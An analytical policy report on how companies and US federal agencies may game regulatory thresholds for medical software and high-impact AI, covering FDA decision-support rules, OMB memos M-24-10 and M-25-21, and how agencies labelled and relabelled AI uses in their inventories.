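Suppose a program finds one suitable drug for a patient. Under the 2022 rule, its maker could add two inferior drugs and still rank the suitable one first, because the FDA allowed ranked lists. The calculation would be the same, and most doctors would probably choose the same drug. A hurried doctor might occasionally pick one of the others by mistake.

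FDA's aim was sensible because a doctor who sees alternatives may think harder before accepting the computer's first choice. But this works only if the alternatives are worth considering. A regulator could check this by looking at how often doctors choose each option. If nobody picks the second or third drug in thousands of cases, those options are probably padding. A company that padded its list was gaming the threshold by this report's definition, but FDA deserves much of the blame for a rule that rewarded padding.

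The 2026 policy removes much of the incentive to pad a list of diagnoses, but it creates an incentive to cut real alternatives. In one of FDA's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but FDA gives no figure for that term. A program might assign a 94% chance that a patient's anemia comes from poor diet and a 5% chance that it comes from bowel cancer. With a 10% cutoff, the doctor would see only the diet explanation, but with a 1% cutoff the doctor would also see the possibility of cancer and might order a test. The maker chooses the cutoff, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen which diagnoses the program left out.

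### Splitting a product

Because FDA judges each software function separately, a company can also change which functions it combines in one program. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. If the program also analyzes the image, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee.

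A company could sell an FDA-cleared program that marks suspicious spots on a scan and a separate program that writes the report. If the radiologist examines the scan between the two steps, the split adds a real check, and FDA has good reason not to review the second program. But if the radiologist just clicks to accept the marks, the two programs together go from image to diagnosis even though FDA has reviewed only the first.

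The sales contract and the software's logs could show whether the image program and the report writer are one product or two. If a hospital can buy the report writer only with the image program, they are probably one product. Logs showing that radiologists typically spend four seconds between the steps would suggest that nobody is checking the image program's marks.

### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

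General-purpose chatbots give medical advice without a medical label. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that these products carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. A company that sold the same model specifically to advise patients on treatment would be selling a medical device.

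The same model can do both medical and non-medical work. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists clinical note-taking, patient guidance and diagnosis among the uses of health applications built on language models. A user can move from one use to another in a single chatbot conversation, while the company's stated purpose for the product stays the same.

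Instructions to the model may not keep it below the medical threshold either, as Weissman and colleagues found with two models that are now old. A company that relies on an instruction should therefore retest it on each new model, using the kinds of questions patients and doctors ask.

Software that a company intends for reading heart tracings is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that accepts images can attempt the same task even if its maker never added a medical feature. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested such models on images of children's heart tracings and concluded that the evidence did not support routine use outside validated, supervised settings.

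To stay excluded from medical device regulation, software for doctors must also let them review the basis for its advice. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that language models fail this requirement because their explanations are just more output and may not reflect how they reached a recommendation, and their citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The problem with explanations is less serious than it sounds, since a doctor can check a recommended dose against the drug's label without knowing how the model works. Bad citations are more serious because the doctor would have to open every source to find them.

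#### FDA's position in 2026

FDA has not clearly settled how its rules apply to these chatbots. Its written rules treat software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device. But Karow reports that on the day FDA issued the two revised policies, Commissioner Makary told Fox Business that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation. A company could describe nearly any chatbot answer as information, including advice that a patient with chest pain can wait until morning.

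The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose regulatory status had become less clear. It says that FDA's revised wellness policy addressed the problem only partially, by explaining how the policy applies to wearables.

Software that advises patients received little oversight even where its medical purpose was obvious. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (Naved and Luo, 2024) examined the symptom checkers on the websites of 647 American health systems. These tools ask about symptoms and suggest where to seek care. The paper found that developers had released many such tools to millions of people, while the FDA still had no enforced guidance on decision support for patients.

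Most general-purpose chatbots are poor examples of gaming the medical threshold, because their makers did not start with a medical product and disguise it. The intended-use test suits products with a few definite purposes, and a chatbot has thousands. A medical disclaimer would look more like gaming if the company also advertised the chatbot as a way to diagnose symptoms. Testing the chatbot's medical answers would be much weaker evidence of gaming, since a careful company would do that for safety.

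In its warning letter to WHOOP, FDA treated customers' actual use as evidence that the disclaimers did not work. The same reasoning could have applied to chatbots. A regulator could sample conversations, with personal details removed, to see how often people ask for a diagnosis or treatment and how often the chatbot gives one. These rates would show more about the chatbot's role in medicine than its terms of service do.

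### How common is avoidance?

Nobody knows how often companies design products to avoid review. WHOOP's case became public because FDA sent a warning letter. A company that removes an input or adds a second option leaves no such record, and the federal government keeps no registry of software that is not a medical device.

FDA's correspondence with companies would be a biased sample. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device makers, say that smaller and more cautious companies used to ask FDA about products that resembled those of large technology firms, and were told that their own products were devices. If that was common, asking put companies at a disadvantage, and those most determined to avoid review had good reason not to ask.

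Researchers could use FDA's January 2026 changes to measure one kind of avoidance by comparing screenshots and release notes from before and after. FDA did not ask for public comment first, so most companies probably had little time to prepare. If many programs soon replaced their lists with single answers while the underlying model stayed the same, the lists were probably there to satisfy FDA.

Europe could provide a comparison, because the EU's rule for medical software does not depend on whether a program gives one answer or several. If, from 2022 to 2025, a company showed European doctors one recommendation and American doctors three, the American rule would be the most likely explanation, unless treatment guidelines or available drugs also differed.

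Internal design documents could show the motive more directly. But even an email proposing two extra options to avoid FDA oversight would not prove that the product was as risky as before. To test that, researchers would need to run the old and new versions on the same patients' records and compare the errors, including how often doctors noticed them.

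## How US federal policy defines high-impact AI

Each federal agency applies the definition of high-impact AI to its own projects, and if a project meets the definition, the agency must pay for the testing and paperwork. Medical software companies are in a similar position, since a company's description of its own product largely decides which rules apply.

The government began by listing its AI uses without sorting them by risk. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* traces the yearly use case inventories to a December 2020 executive order from the first Trump administration. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The early inventories were often late or inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and even an accurate entry doesn't require an agency to test anything. OMB added a risk threshold in March 2024.

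### From "a basis" to "a principal basis"

OMB published a draft policy on November 1, 2023, received 208 comments, and issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The memo created two categories, which could overlap.

AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of these:

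- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in housing, credit or employment
- access to critical government resources or services

AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

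Summaries of the memo can describe its test differently because the memo also contains the phrase "control or significantly influence", in the introduction to an appendix listing the purposes OMB presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The wording of both the test and that introduction changed between the draft and the final memo, and again in 2025.

| Part of the policy | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
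|---|---|---|---|
| Definition for rights | Output is "a basis" for a decision or action | Output is "a principal basis" | "A principal basis", in one definition for both rights and safety |
| Definition for safety | AI could "meaningfully impact" safety, whatever the role of its output | Output produces an action or is "a principal basis" for a decision | Same as above |
| List of presumed uses | AI that helps "control or meaningfully influence" outcomes | AI that helps "control or significantly influence" outcomes | AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision or action |

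In 2024, the list therefore covered more systems than the definitions did. For example, a prison agency might use a model to score a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the parole board might read the score along with five other reports. The score could significantly influence the board without being a principal basis for its decision. Under M-24-10, the agency had to treat the model as rights-impacting unless the agency's chief AI officer found that the model did not meet the definition. The officer had to base this finding on a documented risk assessment of that particular system, could not delegate it, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

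Writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, Suher Adi criticized OMB's draft definitions, calling the purposes presumed to be safety-impacting "very broad in scope" and warning that the extra requirements would discourage agencies from adopting useful technology. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, asked OMB to keep the introduction to the rights list largely unchanged so that the list would still cover more than AI that directly controls an outcome.

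Each side got part of what it wanted. OMB kept the introduction broad, with some wording changes such as replacing "meaningfully" with "significantly", but it narrowed both definitions. In its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB notes the complaint that the definitions could cover innocuous uses and says that it adjusted some language. It does not explain why it added "principal" before "basis", though this is probably the most important change. Under the draft, a model that supplied one of ten facts behind a benefits decision could count as "a basis" for it, but under the final memo the agency could argue that the other nine facts mattered more.

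OMB rejected two other designs. Some commenters wanted a complete list of covered uses, which would have spared agencies from interpreting a definition. OMB answered that the government has too many missions for any list to be complete, and that the same use can be risky in one agency and harmless in another. Others wanted several risk tiers, as in the EU's AI Act, but OMB considered a single threshold simpler.

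### M-25-21, step by step

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, merging the earlier memo's two categories into one, high-impact AI. An agency first has to determine whether the policy covers its software. The policy covers machine learning but excludes programs that follow only rules written by people. If one function of a larger computer system uses AI, the policy applies only to that function.

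The agency then applies the definition. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests, which OMB lists as follows:

1. a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
3. the ability to get essential government services or resources
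4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

This definition is broader in one respect than the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person. For example, a forecast that sends more police to one neighborhood could affect residents' civil liberties without concerning any specific resident. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by having an employee sign off.

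The policy then lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification in public places, parole decisions, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring and benefits fraud detection. FedScoop noted that the list omits election integrity and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, both of which were on the 2024 lists. Emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody decisions are also missing. These uses can still be high-impact because the list is not exhaustive, but agencies no longer presume that they are.

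An official who thinks a use on the list does not meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB doesn't specify what the notice must contain, and it no longer requires a risk assessment.

The memo is inconsistent about when agencies must report these determinations to OMB. Its text requires them to do so only on request, but a table of deadlines at the end requires them to report directly. The text also requires a public summary of each determination, with detailed instructions to follow. OMB's 2025 reporting guidance includes instructions for summaries of waivers but not of determinations. An agency could fill in every field of the inventory form correctly and still violate the memo by publishing nothing about its determinations.

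If the use is high-impact, the agency must follow the seven minimum practices, which range from testing before deployment to giving people a way to submit feedback. The impact assessment is the most detailed. In it, the agency must compare the AI's expected benefit with its existing process, describe the data, and document possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also estimate costs, schedule reassessments, and include an independent reviewer's comments, and someone must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices for high-impact AI or safely stop using it.

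M-25-21 appears to be still in force in December 2026. In August, OPM advised that some hiring tools probably fall outside the memo's high-impact category, FedScoop reported, and the SBA's inspector general used the memo's definition in September. Newer federal documents have dealt mostly with buying AI rather than with which uses are high-impact. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies' contracts for language models to include terms on those principles, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports on purchasing terms for vendors from the General Services Administration, with a start date of October 19, 2026.

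### Which duties survived

Most of the 2024 duties survived in some form. The main losses concern people on the receiving end of a decision.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in a real-world context | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data quality | Similar subjects, plus costs and a signature accepting the risk |
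| Independent review | By the chief AI officer, an AI board or another suitable office | By someone in the agency who did not work on development |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
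| Public feedback | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | A way to submit comments, where appropriate |
| Testing for unequal performance across demographic groups | For rights-impacting AI | No separate test, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| Notice to a person after an adverse decision | For rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |
| Choice of a human alternative | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | None outside pilots |

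M-24-10 barred agencies from using AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. M-25-21 has no such rule, but it requires agencies to stop using the AI if they cannot properly mitigate the risk or do not follow the minimum practices. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the new impact assessment as a shift from precaution to a tradeoff between benefits and risks. That is a smaller change, because agencies already had to weigh benefits against risks in 2024. The new assessment must be signed by the person who accepts the risk, which is an improvement because an auditor can later ask that person why they accepted it.

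Langevin also argues that the remedies have narrowed, which is true of notice and the right to choose a human alternative. But appeals now cover more systems. In 2024, agencies had to offer appeals only for rights-impacting AI, not for systems that were purely safety-impacting.

Dropping the notice requirement makes the remaining appeals less useful. Someone who is refused a loan by letter may have a right to human review of the AI's part in the refusal, but M-25-21 does not require the letter to mention AI. Other laws may require the agency to give reasons, and OMB said in 2024 that its policy did not replace those laws. But an applicant who doesn't know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask whether it used the wrong income figure.

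### A presumption that assumes its own answer

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action and that decision or action has a significant effect on one of the six interests. OMB's 2025 list of presumed high-impact uses settles only the second condition, because it covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. For parole, the list settles that the decision has a significant effect, which nobody would dispute. The agency must still decide whether the model's score is a principal basis for the board's decision, which is harder to judge and which the agency might want to decide in its own favor.

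Under a literal reading, the prison agency could conclude that the score is not a principal basis for the decision because its parole board reads six reports, and that the presumption therefore does not apply. No official would then have to write to the chief AI officer to rebut it. Under M-24-10, the same model was presumed to be rights-impacting because it significantly influenced the outcome.

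OMB's requirement for a written determination can also be read more broadly. It covers uses "in these categories", and a footnote explains that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The footnote makes most sense if "category" means a subject such as parole. On this reading, an official who thinks a parole score plays only a minor role would have to explain this in writing.

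The broader reading is better because the literal one leaves the written determination with almost no purpose. An official who had already accepted that the score was a principal basis could place the system outside the definition only by arguing that parole has no significant effect on a prisoner. But the literal reading follows the words of the list more closely, and an agency that wants to avoid paperwork has good reason to choose it. OMB could settle which reading applies by removing the "principal basis" condition from the introduction to the list.

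### Exemptions, waivers and lighter reporting

An agency can also avoid some or all of the duties without disputing the definition. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI while it is a component of a national security system, a legal category for certain sensitive government computer systems. OMB explains that other policies govern these systems, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2024, OMB also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which left these systems to a separate memorandum. President Trump has continued to set separate policy for national security AI, issuing a directive in June 2026 that pushes national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

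Civil liberties groups worried that agencies could apply this exclusion too broadly. The ACLU (2023) asked OMB to reconsider it and to reemphasize that the policy applies to law enforcement and immigration agencies. Other commenters feared that an agency could exempt a system that had only a trivial security purpose. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify and that agencies should not make the designation lightly. This reply doesn't fully address systems with two purposes. If border officers use one system to look for both terrorists and people who have overstayed a visa, the security purpose could exempt the immigration decisions as well.

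Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices whatever they use AI for, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices. An intelligence agency's tool for screening job applicants is therefore exempt even if it handles no secrets. The Defense Department has no equivalent exemption, so its AI outside national security systems is subject to the minimum practices. It does not have to list its AI uses one by one, but in 2024 OMB required it to publish the total number of its rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses. M-25-21 has no such requirement, so outsiders are less likely to notice if the department classifies very little as high-impact.

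M-25-21 does not cover basic and applied research unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for agency use. A scientist who uses a model to classify galaxies, for example, makes no decisions about people that would require an appeals process. But some research projects start to affect people. A health agency might study whether a model can predict missed appointments, and clinic staff might begin to use the predictions to decide whom to call. OMB requires agencies to list research AI in the inventory if it helps to "control or significantly influence" decisions about individuals, a phrase kept from 2024, but M-25-21 has no matching sentence. The agency would therefore have to list the model but could still argue that the minimum practices do not apply to it.

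The exemption for pilots is new. In 2024 OMB encouraged small trials as the last stage of testing, but did not excuse them from the minimum practices if they took place in real-world conditions. Under M-25-21 a pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, when possible.
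- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

Pilots are useful because some faults appear only when real staff use a system on real cases. An agency that had to finish all the documentation before a trial might never run one, and might then deploy the system everywhere at once. But OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's scale or duration, or on how many times a chief AI officer can recertify it. Agencies list pilots in the inventory but are asked about testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so readers cannot tell which of the practices an agency found practicable in a pilot.

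A chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system. The officer must first conclude, from a written risk assessment, that a practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The 2024 memo used the same words, although Langevin calls the current standard more permissive. The wording leaves room for judgment, since an understaffed agency could see nearly any delay as an impediment. But waivers leave a better record than the other ways of avoiding the practices. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency publishes a summary.

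This creates a poor incentive to classify AI as not high-impact instead of granting a waiver. A waiver excuses the agency from one or more practices and requires a risk assessment, whereas a determination that the AI is not high-impact excuses the agency from all seven and requires only a document of unspecified content. Read literally, the list may not require even the document. Langevin found that two agencies, the Department of Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, expected to grant no waivers. They may have intended to comply in full, but officials could also avoid the need for waivers by determining that systems are not high-impact.

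Common commercial tools get lighter reporting but no exemption from the minimum practices. For the 2025 inventory, OMB named 20 ordinary uses that an agency could report together, such as scheduling meetings, sorting email, writing first drafts and summarizing long reports. It reasoned that listing every such use separately would be impractical now that so much office software contains AI, but a high-impact use still needs its own entry.

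An agency's description can make a high-impact use sound ordinary. In its 2024 response to comments, OMB gave the example of a program that summarizes text, and wrote that testing it for news articles is very different from testing it for veterans' benefits applications. If a summary leaves out the one medical report that supports a veteran's claim, the official may refuse the claim without seeing the report. Staff who think of the program as an office tool might include it in the collective entry and never ask whether its output is a principal basis for the refusal.

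### A fraud detector goes through the procedure

A hypothetical agency pays heating aid to 50,000 households. It buys a machine-learning model that gives each household a fraud score from 0 to 100. A score above 80 automatically pauses the payment until an investigator has checked the case, which usually takes three weeks. In a typical winter, 1,000 households score above 80, and 300 of them have committed fraud. The other 700 have done nothing wrong but go without the money for three weeks.

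The policy covers the model because it uses machine learning and is neither research nor part of a national security system. The policy would not apply if the agency had instead written a fixed rule that paused payments whenever two households gave the same bank account, even if that rule stopped as many legitimate payments as the model does.

Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The score is also a principal basis for pausing the payment, since the computer uses nothing else, and the pause affects access to a government benefit. The model is therefore high-impact. An investigator's later check doesn't change this, because the household has already lost the payment.

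To comply, the agency could test the model on closed cases from earlier winters to see how many honest households it would have flagged. The impact assessment would compare the fraud the model prevents with the harm those mistakes cause, and an independent reviewer might ask why the threshold is 80 and not 90. After deployment, the agency would track what share of flags are false and train investigators not to treat a high score as proof. As a fail-safe, payments could restart automatically if nobody had looked at a case within a week. Households would need a way to appeal and to comment.

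M-24-10 would also have required the agency to tell each household if the model led to an adverse decision, though the agency could have delayed the notice during an active investigation. It would not have had to let households opt out, because OMB exempted AI used solely against fraud from this requirement. Of the two protections lost in 2025, then, only notice matters for this tool.

Now suppose the agency keeps paying every household and uses the scores only to decide which cases investigators open first. An official could argue that the investigator's findings, not the score, are the principal basis for stopping a payment. This is a fair argument if investigators gather their own evidence and often clear people with high scores. It is much weaker if a high score alone means a household must send in bank statements within ten days or lose its aid, a burden that households with lower scores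 do not face.

Under the 2024 policy, this second design would still have been presumed rights-impacting because the scores significantly influence who loses aid. The chief AI officer would have had to assess the risk before deciding otherwise. Under the 2025 policy, the official can write a short determination or, on a literal reading, write nothing. Changing the system from pausing payments to ranking cases lowers the risk, so the change alone isn't gaming the rules. The agency would be gaming them if it relabeled the score as a "ranking aid" while investigators kept stopping payments for nearly everyone who scored above 80.

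The agency could also start with a pilot of the original design, limited to 5,000 households for one winter. If those households resembled the rest, the model would flag about 100 of them, 70 of them honest. The agency could say that it can't offer an opt-out, because people who commit fraud would be the first to use it, and that an appeals process is not practicable for so few cases. If the chief AI officer certified the pilot, it could then run lawfully while the 70 honest households waited three weeks for their heating money with no special way to object.

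## What agencies labelled high-impact, and what they relabelled

Agencies have now classified their AI uses under both policies, and they flagged more uses in 2025 than in 2024 but a smaller share of the total. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses, of which agencies flagged 351 (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports about 3,600 uses for 2025, of which agencies labeled 445 (12.3%) high-impact.

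FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, for AI they presumed to be high-impact but then decided was not. If they had counted all 110 as high-impact, the high-impact share of all uses would have been 15.4%. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, also lists 445 high-impact uses and 110 in the new category, and gives an exact total of 3,611 uses.

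### Why the totals need care

Published totals for 2024 differ because OMB kept adding late submissions. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported 227 flagged uses that December. By January 23, 2025, OMB had 351. The increase of 124 is exactly the number that the Justice Department flagged, so Justice probably filed late. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 105% growth in total use cases because it still uses an early 2024 total of 1,757. Growth from the later 2024 total was 69%.

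Both years' totals include AI uses that were not in operation. Of the 3,611 uses in AI Analytics' register, agencies had deployed 1,040, were developing or acquiring 1,479, and had retired 314.

Agencies also describe their own systems, and GAO found in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Two had listed software that was not AI. Brookings adds that some offices are still unsure what to report. The figures here omit any use that an agency never listed, such as the SBA's fraud pilot.

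NASA distorts the year-to-year comparison more than any other agency. It reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, only one of them high-impact. With NASA excluded from both years, the flagged share falls from 16.6% in 2024 to 13.9% in 2025, so NASA's new entries account for a little over a third of the overall drop.

NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. It had begun to report research and development uses after changes to the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. Dooren said most of its AI stays in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. NASA had considered three uses potentially high-impact but decided they did not meet the criteria. This account is believable, since a research use such as sorting satellite images for a study involves no decisions about people.

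### Which agencies use the label

The table combines OMB's 2024 figures with AI Analytics' figures for 2025.

| Agency | All uses, 2024 | Flagged, 2024 | All uses, 2025 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 (63%) | 367 | 215 (59%) |
| Justice | 240 | 124 (52%) | 314 | 114 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 (19%) | 238 | 55 (23%) |
| Energy | 79 | 3 (4%) | 340 | 29 (9%) |
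| Social Security | 23 | 9 (39%) | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 (1%) | 447 | 2 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 18 | 0 | 425 | 1 (0.2%) |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has almost half of the government's high-impact uses. It runs hospitals, and OMB presumes that AI for medical diagnosis is high-impact. The VA's high-impact list also includes a voice assistant for its call centers, so it may apply the label more cautiously than other agencies do.

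The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists more AI uses than any other agency but labels almost none of them high-impact. It mostly funds, regulates and studies health care, which explains part of the contrast with the VA. But none of the four uses it flagged in 2024 is now labelled high-impact. HHS did not answer detailed questions for FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, so its only explanations are the short ones in the inventory.

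One of the four helps the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for children who arrive without a parent or are separated from one by border officers. The border agency sends the office details about the parent as free text, which sometimes leaves out required facts. The tool, made by the data company Palantir, extracts the facts and checks whether any are missing. HHS called it safety-impacting in 2024 but now says it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for any decision. That is a fair reason if staff still read the original text. If they search only the extracted data, a wrong name could delay a family's reunion.

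Another tool processes the hundreds of reports that arrive each day about the safety of children who have left the office's care. According to the 2024 entry, the tool would also recommend which reports to handle first. In 2025, HHS listed a very similar tool under a new name, without mentioning priorities, and classified it as not high-impact. The new label is justified if the office dropped the ranking, because that lowered the risk. But if staff still use the tool to decide which reports to open first, the office gamed the classification by changing only the description. An auditor could check by comparing the order in which staff open reports with the tool's output.

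The last two tools would help review applications to health workforce programs, and one would do "the first cut at scoring" of scholarship essays. HHS no longer lists either tool even as presumed high-impact, though neither is in use yet.

HHS lists both of its current high-impact uses as not yet deployed. But according to the entry for one of them, an identity-checking tool at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a contractor began using it in 2024. Deployment status matters because OMB asks about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

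### The same uses in both years

To find out whether agencies relabelled existing AI, researchers have to follow individual uses from one year to the next. OMB made this harder by leaving identification numbers out of its combined 2024 list, and its 2025 guidance lets agencies remove the numbers from their public inventories.

Brookings matched entries by agency and name and found more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024. In 2025 they kept 175 (85%) above the threshold and downgraded the other 32. Eight matched uses became high-impact for the first time, including some for health care billing and diagnosis.

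Nine of the 32 downgraded uses belong to the Justice Department and serve law enforcement. The downgrades include tools that support investigations and machine learning that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision.

OMB's narrower wording in 2025 could produce this pattern even if every official were honest. Significantly influencing a decision was enough to put a tool on the 2024 list, but the 2025 wording requires the tool to be a principal basis for the decision. An FBI tool that ranks threats might meet only the first test. The Justice Department could then drop the label without changing the software or breaking the rule, although a serious threat that the tool ranks too low would be just as dangerous as before.

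The downgrades also explain little of the fall in the overall share. If agencies had kept the label on all 32, the 2025 share would have been 13.2% instead of 12.3%.

The other 144 uses that agencies flagged in 2024 have no match, because agencies retired them, renamed them or stopped listing them. Of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, 262 have no match either. Matching by name misses any use that an agency renamed and relabelled at the same time, as HHS seems to have done with its child-safety reports. If agencies rename downgraded uses more often than others, the 85% figure is too high.

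### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. They had already put off much of this work once. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) found that 206 of the 227 uses in the early 2024 count had extensions of up to a year. ICTworks treats this as 91% non-compliance, which is too harsh because the extensions were official. Still, the extensions show how few systems had the safeguards in place when the 2024 policy first required them.

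FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some agencies had finished the required work, and others had removed AI uses from the high-impact category, so the requirement no longer applied to those uses.

The Department of Energy relabeled its only two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build their own assistants. Energy did not respond to FedScoop. The original label was probably wrong for the office assistant, since OMB counts drafting text and summarizing reports among ordinary uses, though the timing of the change looks bad. Copilot Studio is harder to judge without knowing what the laboratory's staff built with it. They could have built something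 harmless, such as an assistant that finds safety manuals, or something that may not be, such as one that screens job applicants.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the high-impact label from an AI-powered records management system. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes a deployed model that kept the label, which helps choose which hazardous-waste producers to inspect. These choices are more consistent with correcting an excessive label than with avoiding oversight. An agency trying to avoid oversight would have had more reason to relabel the inspection model, because it influences enforcement and did not yet meet all the requirements.

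The VA did not change its labels, but it took four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to development. It also filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 remaining deployed uses, which include software for reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. OMB wants agencies to stop using AI that does not comply, so the VA followed the policy if its staff actually stopped using the four tools.

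The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its one remaining high-impact use removes personal details from records. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for the two uses it kept. The General Services Administration did not classify its uses by risk in the inventory it published.

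Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop published its article, and none of them answered its questions. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, though the department had known about the deadline for a year. Justice's missing update matters more in one respect, because Justice has twice as many high-impact uses as Homeland Security. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* had reported earlier that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments.

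#### Almost no waivers

An agency that could not meet a requirement in time could ask its chief AI officer for a waiver, but hardly any did so publicly. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agencies' compliance plans in the fall of 2025, and no agency said it had approved a waiver.

After the deadline, FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool finds lessons from past projects in the laboratory's documents. It needed no waiver because Energy labels it not high-impact. Someone may have misunderstood the form, or Energy may have changed the label after granting the waiver and left the old answers in place.

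Many agencies had not completed the safeguards, so the lack of waivers suggests that they relabelled uses, changed their stage or missed the deadline.

### Safeguards that agencies did not report

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies did not necessarily skip the safeguards in all of these cases, since someone may have tested a system and left the field blank, or completed seven fields and missed one.

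AI Analytics separates blank fields from other answers. Its figures cover all 445 high-impact uses, including those that agencies had not deployed and so did not have to report on.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
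| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column is a poor measure of failure because many of those uses were still in development. The "in progress" column is more informative because agencies themselves said the work was unfinished. Testing was incomplete for 82 of the 127 uses for which agencies answered that question. Some of the 82 may also have been pilots or projects in development, for which unfinished testing is normal.

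The figures are probably also out of date. They show completed testing for only 45 uses across the government, but the VA alone filled in the fields for 90 deployed uses in April and told FedScoop that it had complied. OMB's combined file therefore seems to omit the VA's update. Brookings published its analysis on April 15, so its 85% figure may omit the update too, and the current share is probably lower.

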